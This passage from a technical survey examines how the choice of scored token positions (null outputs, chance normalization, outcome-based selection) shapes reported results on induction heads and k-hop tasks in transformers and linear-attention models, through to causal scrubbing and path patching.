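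Scoring only the second copy still includes one unpredictable token, the first of that copy. In the shortest test, where the second copy has 64 tokens, this token would add about 0.17 to the average loss of a perfect induction model. With 1,024 tokens in each copy, it would add only 0.01.

The choice of positions also affects attention measurements. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) runs the test on 16 blocks of 128 random tokens and averages the attention from each token in the second copy to its target, the token that followed its first occurrence. Heads that score above 0.3 count as induction heads. Tokens in the first copy have no target, so including them as zeros would roughly halve every score. A head that puts half its attention on the target would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 and no longer count.

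The inflation also depends on how many times the block repeats. Olsson and colleagues use a start token followed by four copies of a block of 25 random tokens. If a test scored every next-token prediction, induction would fail on 26 of 100, one from the start token and 25 from the first copy. A perfect induction model would be right 74% of the time, compared with 50% on a sequence with only two copies.

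## Controlled experiments: small transformers trained on k-hop tasks

The original k-hop experiments score many positions in each string but leave out the null ones. Most later experiments score only the last position. The two designs give very different impressions of how many hops a small transformer can learn. The choice of scored positions explains part of this gap, but training differences probably explain more.

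### Labels at every position

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers. Each input was a number k from 0 to 16, followed by 99 letters from an alphabet of four, and the model had to give the k-hop output at every letter. With zero hops, the correct output is the letter itself. k was chosen at random for each training string, so one model learned all 17 versions of the task. Training lasted 100,000 steps, each on 32 new strings.

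For each k, the test used $n=100$ new strings and this error:

$$\mathrm{err}_k=\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\bigl|\{i:\mathrm{hop}_k(X^s)_i\neq\bot\}\bigr|}\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\bigl\{T(X^s)_i\neq \mathrm{hop}_k(X^s)_i\neq\bot\bigr\}$$

Here $T(X^s)_i$ is the model's output at position $i$ of string $s$. The inner sum counts the wrong outputs at applicable positions, the fraction divides that count by the number of applicable positions in the string, and the outer sum averages over strings.

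This error excludes false answers and counts a missed answer the same as a wrong letter. As printed, the formula also counts the output at the first input token, k, where the correct output is always 0. At 16 hops, a string has about 50 applicable letters, so this easy extra position could lower the reported error by about one percentage point.

The number of hops a model could learn roughly doubled with each extra layer:

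| Layers | Most hops with a small error | Null fraction at that number of hops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 13.1% |
| 5 | 8 | 25.3% |
| 6 | 16 (the most tested) | 49.5% |

The two-layer model solved one hop but had an error of at least 10% on every task with more hops. The three-layer model kept its error within 1% for one and two hops, but its error rose rapidly after that. Sanford and colleagues place the threshold for $k$ hops at $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, the depth of their hand-built transformer. The results fit that formula well when $k$ is a power of two. Between powers of two, the formula allows more hops than the trained models solved accurately, such as three hops with three layers.

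Models with twice the width and twice as many heads performed about as well as narrower models with one more layer, so depth wasn't the only thing that mattered. Even the narrower models had an embedding dimension of 128, which is more than the 100 tokens in the input. Sanford and colleagues note that such a model may memorize many of the earlier tokens instead of following the chain in a few efficient steps.

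The attention patterns are better evidence that the deep models followed chains. In a six-layer model working on 16 hops, heads in layers two to six attended mainly to the positions one, one, two, three and eight hops away, respectively. This is close to the doubling scheme of the hand-built transformer. One head in the last layer attended to the position one, three, five or seven hops away, depending on k.

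### The 61% error, scored again

The four-layer model did badly at 16 hops, with an error of 61%. If it had also been scored at the null positions, and had got all of them right, its all-position error would have been

$$0.505\times 61\%+0.495\times 0\%\approx 31\%$$

If the model had got all of them wrong, the result would have been about 80%. Both figures are approximate, because the 61% is an average over strings and the model may do better on strings with more applicable positions.

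The 31% figure would make a failed model look half successful, the distortion Sanford and colleagues wanted to avoid. A model that guesses among the four letters has a 75% error at applicable positions, so the four-layer model beats guessing by 14 percentage points. If both models recognise every null position, the guessing model's error across all positions is 38%, and the four-layer model's lead shrinks to seven points.

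Scoring all positions could also hide the depth threshold. If the same two error rates held at eight hops, the figure would be 46%, and the model would seem to improve between eight and 16 hops.

The attention patterns support the harsher score. In the four-layer model at 16 hops, a second-layer head still performed the first lookup, but no head in the deeper layers closely matched any longer chain. Sanford and colleagues suspect that the model beat random guessing by using the small alphabet to infer answers, without following the chain.

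### One scored position and a correction for chance

Altabaa and colleagues compute both the score and the training loss only at the last position of each string. The model has five possible outputs: the four letters and ⊥. In their main experiment, each model learned a fixed number of hops (one, two or three) at a fixed string length between 8 and 256.

With short strings, a model can get a high accuracy just by answering ⊥ every time. They correct for this by measuring how far the accuracy $a$ rises above the chance level $b$, the accuracy of the best constant answer:

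$$\tilde a=\frac{a-b}{1-b},\qquad b=\max\left(p,\ \frac{1-p}{4}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the last position is null. The best constant answer is ⊥ if $p$ is large and any one letter if $p$ is small. A constant answer therefore scores at most 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

The formula for null positions in random strings gives the values below. From length 32 onwards, they agree with the published chance level of about a quarter.

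| Hops | Length 8: null / chance | Length 16: null / chance | Length 32: null / chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% / 22.8% | 0.3% / 24.9% | under 0.01% / 25.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% / 35.1% | 2.7% / 24.3% | under 0.01% / 25.0% |
| 3 | 68.0% / 68.0% | 10.5% / 22.4% | 0.07% / 25.0% |

Suppose a three-hop model is right on 90% of strings. Its normalized accuracy is then $(0.90-0.68)/(1-0.68)\approx 69\%$ at length 8 and $(0.90-0.25)/(1-0.25)\approx 87\%$ at length 32.

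When ⊥ is the best constant answer, $b$ equals the null fraction π of the scored positions. The normalized accuracy then has a simple relation to the two separate error rates:

$$1-\tilde a=\frac{E}{1-\pi}=e_A+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,e_0$$

A model that never gives a false answer therefore has a normalized accuracy equal to its accuracy at applicable positions. In this case the correction removes all the credit for correct nulls. False answers, on the other hand, carry extra weight. For three hops at length 8, the factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is about 2.1, which gives these scores for three simple models:

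| Model | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs ⊥ | 68% | 0% |
| Recognises every null, guesses among letters otherwise | 76% | 25% |
| Performs every lookup, never outputs ⊥ | 32% | −112.5% |

The last model can retrieve perfectly, yet it scores far below what it would get by always giving the same answer. Chance normalization makes tasks with different chance levels easier to compare, but it doesn't separate failed lookups from false answers.

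The problem disappears in long strings because they have almost no null positions. At length 32, only about one random string in 1,500 lacks a three-hop answer, or about five of the 8,192 test strings, so a model that never outputs ⊥ would lose almost no accuracy.

Altabaa and colleagues trained 25 models for each combination of task and length, using five training-set sizes and five random seeds. They count a task as solved at a given length if at least one of the 25 reaches a normalized accuracy of 90%. Even by this generous rule, the models solved two hops only at length 8 and never solved three hops. At length 32 and above, the failures must come from lookup, since there are hardly any null outputs to get wrong.

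Even a failing score can come partly from a shortcut. At two hops, for example, copying the current letter gives a normalized accuracy of about 33% in long strings.

Even the success at length 8 is weak evidence of a two-hop algorithm. Only $4\times 3^7=8{,}748$ strings of that length have no doubled letters, and the largest training set, with 65,536 random draws, would have included nearly every possible test string. A model could therefore have memorized the answers. The failure at three hops is more striking as a result, because memorization could have solved that task too.

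A separate experiment tested whether models trained on strings of 8 to 32 letters could handle strings of up to 256. For one hop, five of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding produced a model that passed at every tested length. Models trained on two or three hops did not pass at every length up to 256.

In this experiment, only the shortest strings test whether a model recognises a missing answer. At one hop, about 9% of strings of length 8 have no answer, so a model with perfect lookups that never outputs ⊥ would have a normalized accuracy of about 89% at that length, just below the required 90%. At length 16, the same model would pass easily.

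Altabaa and colleagues also gave the task to five pretrained language models. The prompt stated the lookup rule and told the models to answer "none" if a lookup found no earlier occurrence. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, no model solved even one hop at length 128, where almost every string has an answer. When GPT-5 was allowed to reason first, it solved most of the tasks in the suite, and the k-hop tasks are not listed among the exceptions.

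### Why the two sets of models learned such different numbers of hops

Four-layer models learned four hops in one study and failed at two in the other. Since the failures occurred on strings that almost always have an answer, null outputs can't explain them. Lack of depth can't either, because the hand-built transformer needs only three layers for two or three hops. The training differed in many ways:

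| | Sanford and colleagues | Altabaa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Letters per string | 99 | 8 to 256, fixed for each model |
| Positions with a label | All, by their description | Last only |
| Hops learned by one model | 0 to 16 | One value |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 2,048 |
| Strings per step | 32 | 256 |
| Distinct training strings | New ones at each step | At most 65,536 |
| Position encoding | Absolute | Rotary (relative) |
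| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

A model in the first study received about 240 to 320 million labels during training, depending on whether the loss included null positions, while a model in the second received 524,288. Dividing the first total among the 17 hop counts still leaves each with at least 25 times as many labels as the second study's model received.

Labels at every position may also make learning easier because some fall near the start of the string, where there are few places to search. A mixture of hop numbers also trains the model on single hops, which it needs for two-hop tasks. A model trained only on two-hop answers at the last position gets no direct feedback on whether its first lookup was right.

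The number of distinct strings seems less important. Sanford and colleagues also trained models on fixed sets of 1,000 or 3,000 strings and found that a small set gave results close to those from unlimited new data. But those strings were labelled throughout, so 3,000 of them contain almost 300,000 labelled letters.

Altabaa and colleagues also compared training with and without extra labels on a different task, Edge Existence, in which a model reads a list of connections in a graph and decides whether a particular connection is in the list. Their small transformers failed to learn the task with a label only on the final answer. When they added a label after every connection, marking whether it was the one in question, models solved the task at every length except 128, where the best one reached a normalized accuracy of 87%.

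Both versions scored only the final answer, so the improvement didn't come from adding easy positions to the test. But the second version also moved the question from the end of the input to the beginning, so a causal model could compare each connection with the question as it processed the list. The experiment shows that a small transformer can learn the lookup under better conditions, but not that the labels alone caused the improvement.

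Neither study ran a direct test, which would use the same k-hop strings, architecture and number of steps, and change only the loss mask. One group of models would receive labels at every position and the other only at the last. Scoring both groups at the last position and at all applicable positions would separate the effect of training from the effect of measurement.

### Final answers after 16 and 32 hops

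In other experiments, models reached high accuracy at many more hops when only the final answer was scored. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) tested Mamba models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of attending to every earlier token. Some were looped, meaning they applied the same layers several times. The test followed the final-answer design that Saunshi and colleagues used for looped transformers, with four letters and strings of length 256.

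Berni and colleagues used the same design to test transformers at 32 hops. Their CoTFormer is a looped transformer that can also attend to its own results from earlier passes.

| Study | Model | Layers × passes | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Mamba | 1 × 1 | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| | Mamba | 2 × 1 | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| | Mamba | 4 × 1 | 98.0% | 89.4% |
| | Mamba | 12 × 1 | 99.95% | 99.9% |
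| | Looped Mamba | 1 × 6 | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Berni and colleagues | Transformer | 1 × 1 | – | 46.8% |
| | Transformer | 6 × 1 | – | 61.3% |
| | Looped transformer | 1 × 6 | – | 66.0% |
| | CoTFormer | 1 × 6 | – | 66.2% |

Random guessing gives 25% accuracy in both studies because the answer is always one of the four letters. Berni and colleagues plant a chain in every string, so the reported last-position accuracies cover only applicable positions.

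On the normalized scale, the best transformer in the table scores about 55%, below the 90% that Altabaa and colleagues require. The looped Mamba model scores about 98%. The CoTFormer and the ordinary looped transformer differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is too small a gap to matter with one training run each.

The scores of the shallowest models are harder to interpret. A one-layer transformer of modest size can't perform even one lookup reliably on long inputs, yet one scored 47% on a 32-hop task. The copying shortcut doesn't explain this, because it is right only about a quarter of the time at 32 hops in random strings without doubled letters. The one-layer and two-layer Mamba models were also more accurate at 32 hops than at 16, which would be odd if their scores came from following the chain.

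One possible explanation is that planted strings contain clues to the answer. The filler letters must not interrupt the chain, so the letter a hop must match can't appear between the hop's start and its match. If the chain is spread over a long string, this leaves long stretches with one letter missing, and a shallow model might learn to use them. Testing the same models on ordinary random strings would show how much of their accuracy depends on the planting.

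Even near-perfect final answers don't identify the algorithm. With only four letters, a model that reads from left to right can solve the task without searching back:

1. For each letter, it stores the correct outputs at the position just after that letter's latest occurrence, for every number of hops up to 31.
2. When it reads a new letter, it looks up the stored outputs for that letter. The stored output for 31 hops is the current output for 32, and so on down to one hop.
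3. It then saves the current position's outputs under the letter that came just before.

A table of 128 symbols is enough for 32 hops. An empty entry means the letter has not occurred before, so the same table also gives every null output. This method and repeated search give the same outputs, so scoring every position wouldn't distinguish them. That would require examining attention patterns or intervening inside the model.

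In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) define the task so that every query has an answer. The input is a list of separate pairs followed by a single query token. The model must follow a chain in which the second token of one pair matches the first token of the next, and it makes its prediction at the query. This format suits the paper's mathematical study of how attention circuits form during training, but it does not train the model to handle a missing match.

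### Outputs for the whole string

Liu and colleagues returned to the original format, with an output at every position and a "does-not-exist" symbol as the null output. They trained a separate model for each number of hops from one to four. They wanted to find out how much a transformer can do when training changes only its input and output layers.

With residual connections and layer normalization added to stabilize training, the fully trained models reached 100% accuracy at every number of hops. Models whose fixed weights followed a pattern the researchers had designed did too. The weaker models' scores suggest that accuracy was measured over every position. If so, a perfect score shows that the model finds every answer and recognises every position that has none. Scoring only the applicable positions, or only the last position of long strings, can't show both.

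Accuracies below 100% are less informative. Models with random fixed weights scored between 86% and 96%. Assuming again that every position counts, the null fraction gives the possible range of their errors at applicable positions:

| Hops | Accuracy | All-position error | Null fraction | Possible applicable-position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 0–4.1% |
| 2 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 7.8–15.4% |
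| 3 | 92.6% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 0–8.2% |
| 4 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 0–12.4% |

The one-, three- and four-hop models could have made all their mistakes at null positions, by giving an answer where none exists, while performing every lookup correctly. Only the two-hop model must have made some mistakes at applicable positions. Counting errors at null positions separately would replace each range with a single number.

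Some of the weaker models scored far below random guessing. Without the two stabilizing components, the fully trained one-hop model scored 8.4%, compared with 20% for a random choice among five outputs. A model can score this low by repeating the current letter, which is never the correct answer at one hop because the lookup lands just after an earlier copy of that letter and no letter occurs twice in a row. A model that recognised every null position and otherwise repeated the current letter would score about 4%, all from null outputs.

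## Natural text: measuring induction where earlier text can help

Ordinary text has no ⊥, so a model must predict a real next token even where induction can't help. The current token may also be followed by something different from last time. After "Ada Lovelace", the next "Ada" may begin "Ada Byron". A successful lookup in text therefore gives only a guess, unlike in the k-hop task, where it gives the correct answer by definition.

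### Selecting positions by input or by outcome

An evaluator can therefore define "applicable" positions by input or by outcome. Selecting by input means including every position whose current token has occurred before, which depends only on the text up to that point. Selecting by outcome means including only those positions where copying would also have predicted the next token correctly, which requires knowing that token.

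Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measure the two conditions separately. Frequency is the share of positions whose current token has occurred before. Reliability is the share of those positions where the next token has also followed the current one before. In their example, A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens have all occurred before:

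| Position | Current token | What followed it earlier | What follows it now | Does copying work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | B | Yes |
| 8 | B | C | E | No |
| 9 | E | F | F | Yes |
| 10 | F | A | Nothing | No |

Four of the ten tokens offer an opportunity to copy, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four opportunities succeed, so the reliability is 0.5. The last F counts as a failure only because the sequence ends there. Excluding it would raise the reliability to two thirds, but in a long text one position makes almost no difference.

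A model that always copies predicts the right token at two of the four positions selected by input and at both positions selected by outcome. Selecting by outcome discards every position where copying fails, so this model will always score 100% under that rule, however often copying is wrong elsewhere.

Let $r$ be the reliability, $a_1$ the model's accuracy where copying works and $a_0$ its accuracy where copying fails. Its accuracy over all positions selected by input is

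$$a=r\,a_1+(1-r)\,a_0$$

Always copying gives $a_1=1$ and $a_0=0$, so $a=r$. Selection by outcome reports only $a_1$.

The 100% score requires the selection rule and the model to use the same earlier occurrence. Aoyama and colleagues count a continuation as repeated if it has followed the same token anywhere earlier. In A B A C A B, the final B counts as a repeat, but a head that copies from the most recent A outputs C. The reliability is an upper limit on such a head's accuracy.

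### How often earlier text helps

Aoyama and colleagues counted both quantities in several large text collections. The table gives the averages for sequences of 1,024 GPT-2 tokens. The last column is the product of the two averages, which estimates the share of all positions where copying works.

| Text collection | Frequency | Reliability | Copying works |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 (web pages) | 45.7% | 13.8% | 6% |
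| FineWeb (filtered web pages) | 53.4% | 29.3% | 16% |
| Dolma (mixed sources) | 55.2% | 29.6% | 16% |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 66.7% | 53.5% | 36% |

In CC-100, always copying would be right at no more than about 14% of the positions selected by input. The closest equivalent of the null fraction is the share of tokens that have not occurred earlier in the sequence, which is 54% for CC-100 and 33% for the Pile. As in the k-hop task, this share depends on sequence length. In CC-100 sequences of only 64 tokens, it is 83%.

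Frequency and reliability also affect whether a model develops induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small two-layer models on artificial text, varying both quantities in the second half of each sequence. Induction heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, but not when the values were swapped. Copying works at 9% of the controlled positions in both cases, so selecting positions by outcome would yield the same number of examples. The cases differ in the share of controlled positions where copying is possible but gives the wrong token, which is 1% in the first case and 81% in the second.

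### Zoology and the repeated bigram

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) used selection by outcome to explain why some alternatives to the transformer predicted text less well. These alternatives replace attention with gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens through fixed filters and multiply the result by another transformation of the input. The paper compares the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

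Arora and colleagues selected each token that completes a bigram (a pair of neighbouring tokens) already seen in the context. They excluded bigrams that occurred more than 1,250 times in the 10 billion training tokens, because a model can memorize a common pair such as "of the". The remaining "associative recall hits" made up 6.4% of tokens in the Pile.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall hits | Other tokens |
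|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

Hyena and RWKV were slightly better than attention on the other 93.6% of tokens, so attention's entire lead over them came from the recall hits. To calculate the hits' share of the gap, Arora and colleagues multiplied the difference in average loss on the hits by the hits' share of tokens, then divided by the overall difference in loss. On average, recall hits accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the alternatives. This average caps each model's share at 100%, which it would otherwise exceed for a model that beats attention on the other tokens.

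Scoring only the hits can't detect a model that copies too readily. If an earlier continuation does not recur, the position is counted among the other tokens, and any damage from a wrong copy appears there. Reporting both groups, as Arora and colleagues do, at least makes that damage visible. The selection also misses recall without an exact match, such as predicting "cheaper" after a passage has described a phone as over budget.

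Selecting positions by outcome requires the next token, which is available when analysing a finished text but not while a model is running. Arora and colleagues therefore switched to selecting positions by input when they tried to repair the convolutional models. They added three attention layers that acted only at positions whose current token had occurred before. In the larger of two model sizes, this closed 85% of the gap in loss on the recall hits. Attention at randomly chosen positions did not help.

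They also designed a synthetic task, multi-query associative recall, in which the input lists pairs of keys and values and the model must then recall the values for several keys. After A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, for example, the queries A, C, F, E and B have the answers 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Earlier versions of the task had one query at a fixed position, and gated convolutions solved them perfectly at most lengths. With several queries at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the convolutional models needed a width that grew with the length of the sequence, while attention solved the task with a constant width of 64. Whether the test exposed the weakness seen in real text therefore depended on the number and placement of the scored positions.

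The task scores only the queries, and every query has an answer. In its formal definition, the model checks whether the current token has occurred before and, if so, outputs what followed. The definition specifies no output for a token that hasn't occurred before. Like the k-hop tests with planted chains, the task can't show whether a model recognises a missing answer.

### The same selection on newer models

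In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) applied the Zoology selection to four linear-attention models. These models compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, whereas standard softmax attention keeps every token available. Only 1.7% of tokens qualified, about a quarter of the original share.

Much of the drop came from the text and the tokenizer. Lindqvist and Orvieto used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and Llama 2's tokenizer. Switching to GPT-2's tokenizer raised the share to 2.4%, and switching the text to a subset of the Pile as well raised it to 4.3%. That subset lacks the books and subtitles in the original Pile, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

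The limit on how common a bigram may be matters even more. Without it, 22.7% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu complete a repeated bigram, so the limit removes more than nine tenths of the positions where copying works. Lindqvist and Orvieto's counts before this limit are close to those implied by Aoyama and colleagues' figures. For sequences of 2,048 tokens and the GPT-2 tokenizer, Lindqvist and Orvieto count 20% for FineWeb text and 44% for the Pile, while Aoyama and colleagues' figures imply 19% and 40%.

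The table shows how much each linear model's loss exceeded that of softmax attention. The differences are in nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms. The last row applies the Zoology calculation to these losses.

| | DeltaNet | Gated Linear Attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall hits (1.7%) | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Other tokens (98.3%) | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
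| Share of overall gap due to hits | 7% | 16% | 20% | No gap |

The published losses have only two decimals, so the shares are rough. The true value for Gated DeltaNet could be anywhere from 14% to 33%. All the shares are still far below 82%, so that figure describes the models and text of the 2023 comparison and is not a general measure of how much recall matters. Kimi Delta Attention is worse at recall than softmax attention but has a lower average loss, so an average over all tokens would hide this weakness.

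### Selecting tokens that depend on distant text

Many bigrams recur within a few sentences, so testing long contexts requires a narrower selection. *Just read twice* (2024) scores only the last 1,024 tokens of 2,048-token sequences, because one of its models processes the first half in both directions and only the second half can test prediction. For one analysis, the paper also requires the two occurrences of a bigram to be at least 1,024 tokens apart.

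Lindqvist and Orvieto split their recall hits at 512 tokens from the earlier occurrence. About 17% of the hits, or only 0.3% of all tokens, were at least that far away. DeltaNet's disadvantage rose from 0.12 nats on the nearer hits to 0.46 on the more distant ones, and Kimi Delta Attention's rose from 0.07 to 0.33.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested whether the difficulty lay in matching or only in distance. They grouped rare tokens at their second mention by whether the preceding token was the same as at the first mention. When the first mention was at least 512 tokens back, the linear models' losses exceeded those of softmax attention by 0.52 to 0.85 nats if the preceding token matched, but by only 0.02 to 0.20 nats if it did not. Softmax attention therefore had its clearest advantage where the preceding token provided an exact cue, as an induction lookup requires.

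Distance alone doesn't show that a prediction depends on distant text, because nearby words may be enough to predict the token. A more direct approach is to hide the distant text and see whether the prediction gets worse. Fang and colleagues used this idea in LongCE, a training loss from 2025 that gives more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. Lindqvist and Orvieto adapted it by computing, for each actual next token $y_i$,

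$$\Delta_i=\log p_{\text{full}}(y_i)-\log p_{\text{short}}(y_i)$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the probability the model gives the token with the full context, and $p_{\text{short}}$ is the probability it gives with only the preceding text in a window of at most 512 tokens. A token gets extra weight only if $\Delta_i$ exceeds 1, which means the full context makes it more than about 2.7 times as probable. The weight is then $e^{\Delta_i}$, capped at 5. The token must also have at least 128 tokens of short context, because otherwise almost any token near the start of a window would seem to depend on distant text.

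This is selection by outcome again, since $\Delta_i$ depends on the actual next token. If distant text makes the model confidently copy the wrong token, $\Delta_i$ is negative and the actual next token gets no extra weight. The selection also depends on the model because, as Lindqvist and Orvieto point out, a useful distant cue adds no extra weight until the model has learned to use it.

That dependence would be a serious problem in a test, because if each model selected its own positions, a model that could barely use distant text might be scored on a few easy tokens and a better model on many hard ones. An evaluator could avoid this by using one reference model to select the positions for all the others, although the test would then miss any cue that the reference model can't use.

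In training, the weighting worked well together with repeated sentences, which Lindqvist and Orvieto inserted into the text to create more opportunities for recall. Using both during the last fifth of training brought all four linear models level with normally trained softmax attention on the distant recall hits. However, average perplexity on two standard language-modelling tests rose by 2.0, so whether the models had improved depended on which tokens an evaluator scored.

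### Late tokens and random tokens

Olsson and colleagues select token positions much more simply for their in-context learning score. They take the loss at the 500th token of each text, subtract the loss at the 50th, and average over many texts. A more negative score means the model predicts better when it has more context. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

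The score doesn't account for whether copying could help at either position. It measures any use of context, including recognising topic or style, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. Chances to copy also become more common later in a text. The counts for CC-100 imply that about 24% of tokens between positions 33 and 64 have occurred before, compared with about 46% between positions 257 and 512. The share of positions where copying works rises from about 2% to 6%. A model could therefore get a better score just because later positions offer more chances to copy.

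Prefix matching measures induction more directly. It tests how much a head attends to its target in a repeated block of random tokens. It scores only the second copy, where copying always works, so selecting positions by input or by outcome gives the same set. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on familiar phrases.

But a test in which copying always works can't show whether a head stops copying when that would lead to a wrong prediction. Prefix matching measures only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head's output to make the attended token more likely.

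*What Survives the Reset* used prefix matching to study why training on one body of text can help a model learn another. The experimenters trained models on ordinary language, sequences of grammatical labels or an artificial language of brackets. They then replaced everything tied to the old vocabulary and trained the models on English. Random tokens suited this design because a test on them doesn't depend on what a model has learned about particular words.

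Pretraining on English gave a perplexity advantage over a model without pretraining. This advantage peaked at about 30%, while only the pretrained model had induction heads, and shrank as the other model formed induction heads between about 15 million and 30 million words. The advantage from pretraining on the bracket language peaked at about 15% before any model had induction heads, so something else must have caused it. The timing links induction heads to the advantage from English, but the experimenters call this evidence correlational and went on to alter the heads directly.

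### Correct copies from other sources

A correct prediction at a selected position may not come from an induction head. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their models a 2,048-token passage twice in a row, so that copying would work almost everywhere in the repetition. Softmax attention correctly predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens, and DeltaNet 56%. But DeltaNet could predict about half of the tokens in such passages the first time it saw them, so most of its correct predictions in the repetition were probably ordinary predictions from the preceding words.

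Memorised facts can have the same effect. In another test, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in documents from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with unrelated words. When asked the original questions, Kimi Delta Attention still gave the old answer 14.6% of the time, almost as often as with no document (15.1%). It gave the replacement 14.4% of the time. When the prompt instead repeated the four words just before the answer in the document, the model gave the replacement 60.3% of the time and the old answer 4.8%. Altering a document can thus separate recall of its text from memorised facts, although it does not identify the heads responsible.

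In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) added attention to the selection rule. For each head in a two-layer transformer, they collected the predictions that worsened most when they disabled that head. A prediction counted as induction only if the next token completed a repeated sequence and the head's strongest attention fell on the right earlier token. Two of the 16 heads qualified as induction heads. Eleven others mainly predicted memorised patterns, such as common phrases and closing brackets.

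Even this stricter rule doesn't fully separate induction from memorised phrases. Wang and colleagues checked for induction first and considered memorised phrases only if that check failed. If a familiar phrase appeared twice in a text and the head attended to the right place, they counted the prediction as induction, even if the model would have completed the phrase anyway.

Attention patterns also don't always predict whether a model copies correctly. Some of the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained had heads with high prefix-matching scores but copied random tokens inaccurately. Others copied accurately although no head scored well on prefix matching. These models were trained on text in which copying almost always gave the correct next token, but the underlying word statistics did not help predict it. Some of their heads still made the correct token more likely. Aoyama and colleagues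 could not explain how, but suggest that these heads may use another mechanism for induction.

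## Interventions: testing a circuit only where it should act

To test whether a head causes a model to copy, researchers remove or alter the head while the model runs and measure how much worse the predictions get. This test is more direct than examining attention patterns or checking for correct predictions, neither of which proves that the head causes the copying. Removing a component is called ablation. Later layers still need some input from the missing head, so the experimenter replaces its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text.

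The measured damage depends on the scored positions, just as an error rate does. Suppose a circuit should act at a share $s$ of positions, and removing it raises the average loss by $D_1$ there and by $D_0$ elsewhere. The rise over all positions is

$$D=s\,D_1+(1-s)\,D_0$$

If removing an induction head raises the loss by 2 nats at 5% of positions and changes nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.1 nats, and the head looks unimportant. The head may also copy wrongly at some of the other positions, so that removing it improves the predictions there. An improvement averaging 0.05 nats across the other 95% would roughly halve the measured rise in average loss. Scoring only the 5% would show the full 2-nat increase but miss the wrong copies.

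### Causal scrubbing on chosen tokens

Researchers at Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads with a method called causal scrubbing. The experimenter states a hypothesis about which signals inside the model matter for a behaviour. The model then runs on one text, but every signal that supposedly doesn't matter comes from a second, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should be as good as before.

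The model was attention-only, with two layers of eight heads each. The researchers used the attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. Second-layer heads often attended to the first token of the text when the current token was new, much as the start-token construction predicts.

The test scored only positions whose current token was on a list. The list was based on a comparison of two simple predictors of the token that follows a given token A. The first used only how often each token follows A in general. The second adjusted those frequencies according to what had followed A earlier in the same text. Token A went on the list if the second predictor was better on average by a set margin.

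This is selection by input, because the choice of positions did not depend on the next token. The scored positions therefore included some where copying would be wrong and some where the listed token had not occurred before.

On these positions the model had an average loss of 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads from an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. A hypothesis that gives a loss of $L$ therefore recovers this share of the damage:

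$$\frac{0.213-L}{0.213-0.160}$$

The standard account recovered only 35%. It claims that an induction head's queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and its keys only on the previous-token head. The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times:

| What the induction heads use | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, each with its average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
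| Also the last three tokens when forming queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the actual attention of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
| As above, but with those three heads reduced to reading the current token and the previous-token head to two typical patterns | 89% |

The last hypothesis recovers slightly less than the one before it but makes more specific claims, so it is arguably the better explanation. All the hypotheses concern the listed tokens. The researchers report recovering a smaller share when they score every token, but give no figures. They suspect these heads also do things other than induction, which would explain the drop.

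Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested similar claims on a model of the same design, but scored every token in texts of 300 tokens. Causal scrubbing compared average losses, so a rise at one token could cancel a fall at another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided this by taking the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging.

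| Part of the standard account | Listed tokens, average loss | All tokens, absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 90% | 64.1% |
| Queries | 51% | 48.7% |
| Keys | 79% | 53.3% |
| All three together | 35% | 28.2% |

The two columns differ in both positions and measure, so the gap can't be attributed to positions alone. For keys, causal scrubbing allowed the previous-token head to pass on only the immediately preceding token, whereas path patching let it use any earlier token. The looser path-patching claim should be easier to satisfy, yet it scored 26 points lower.

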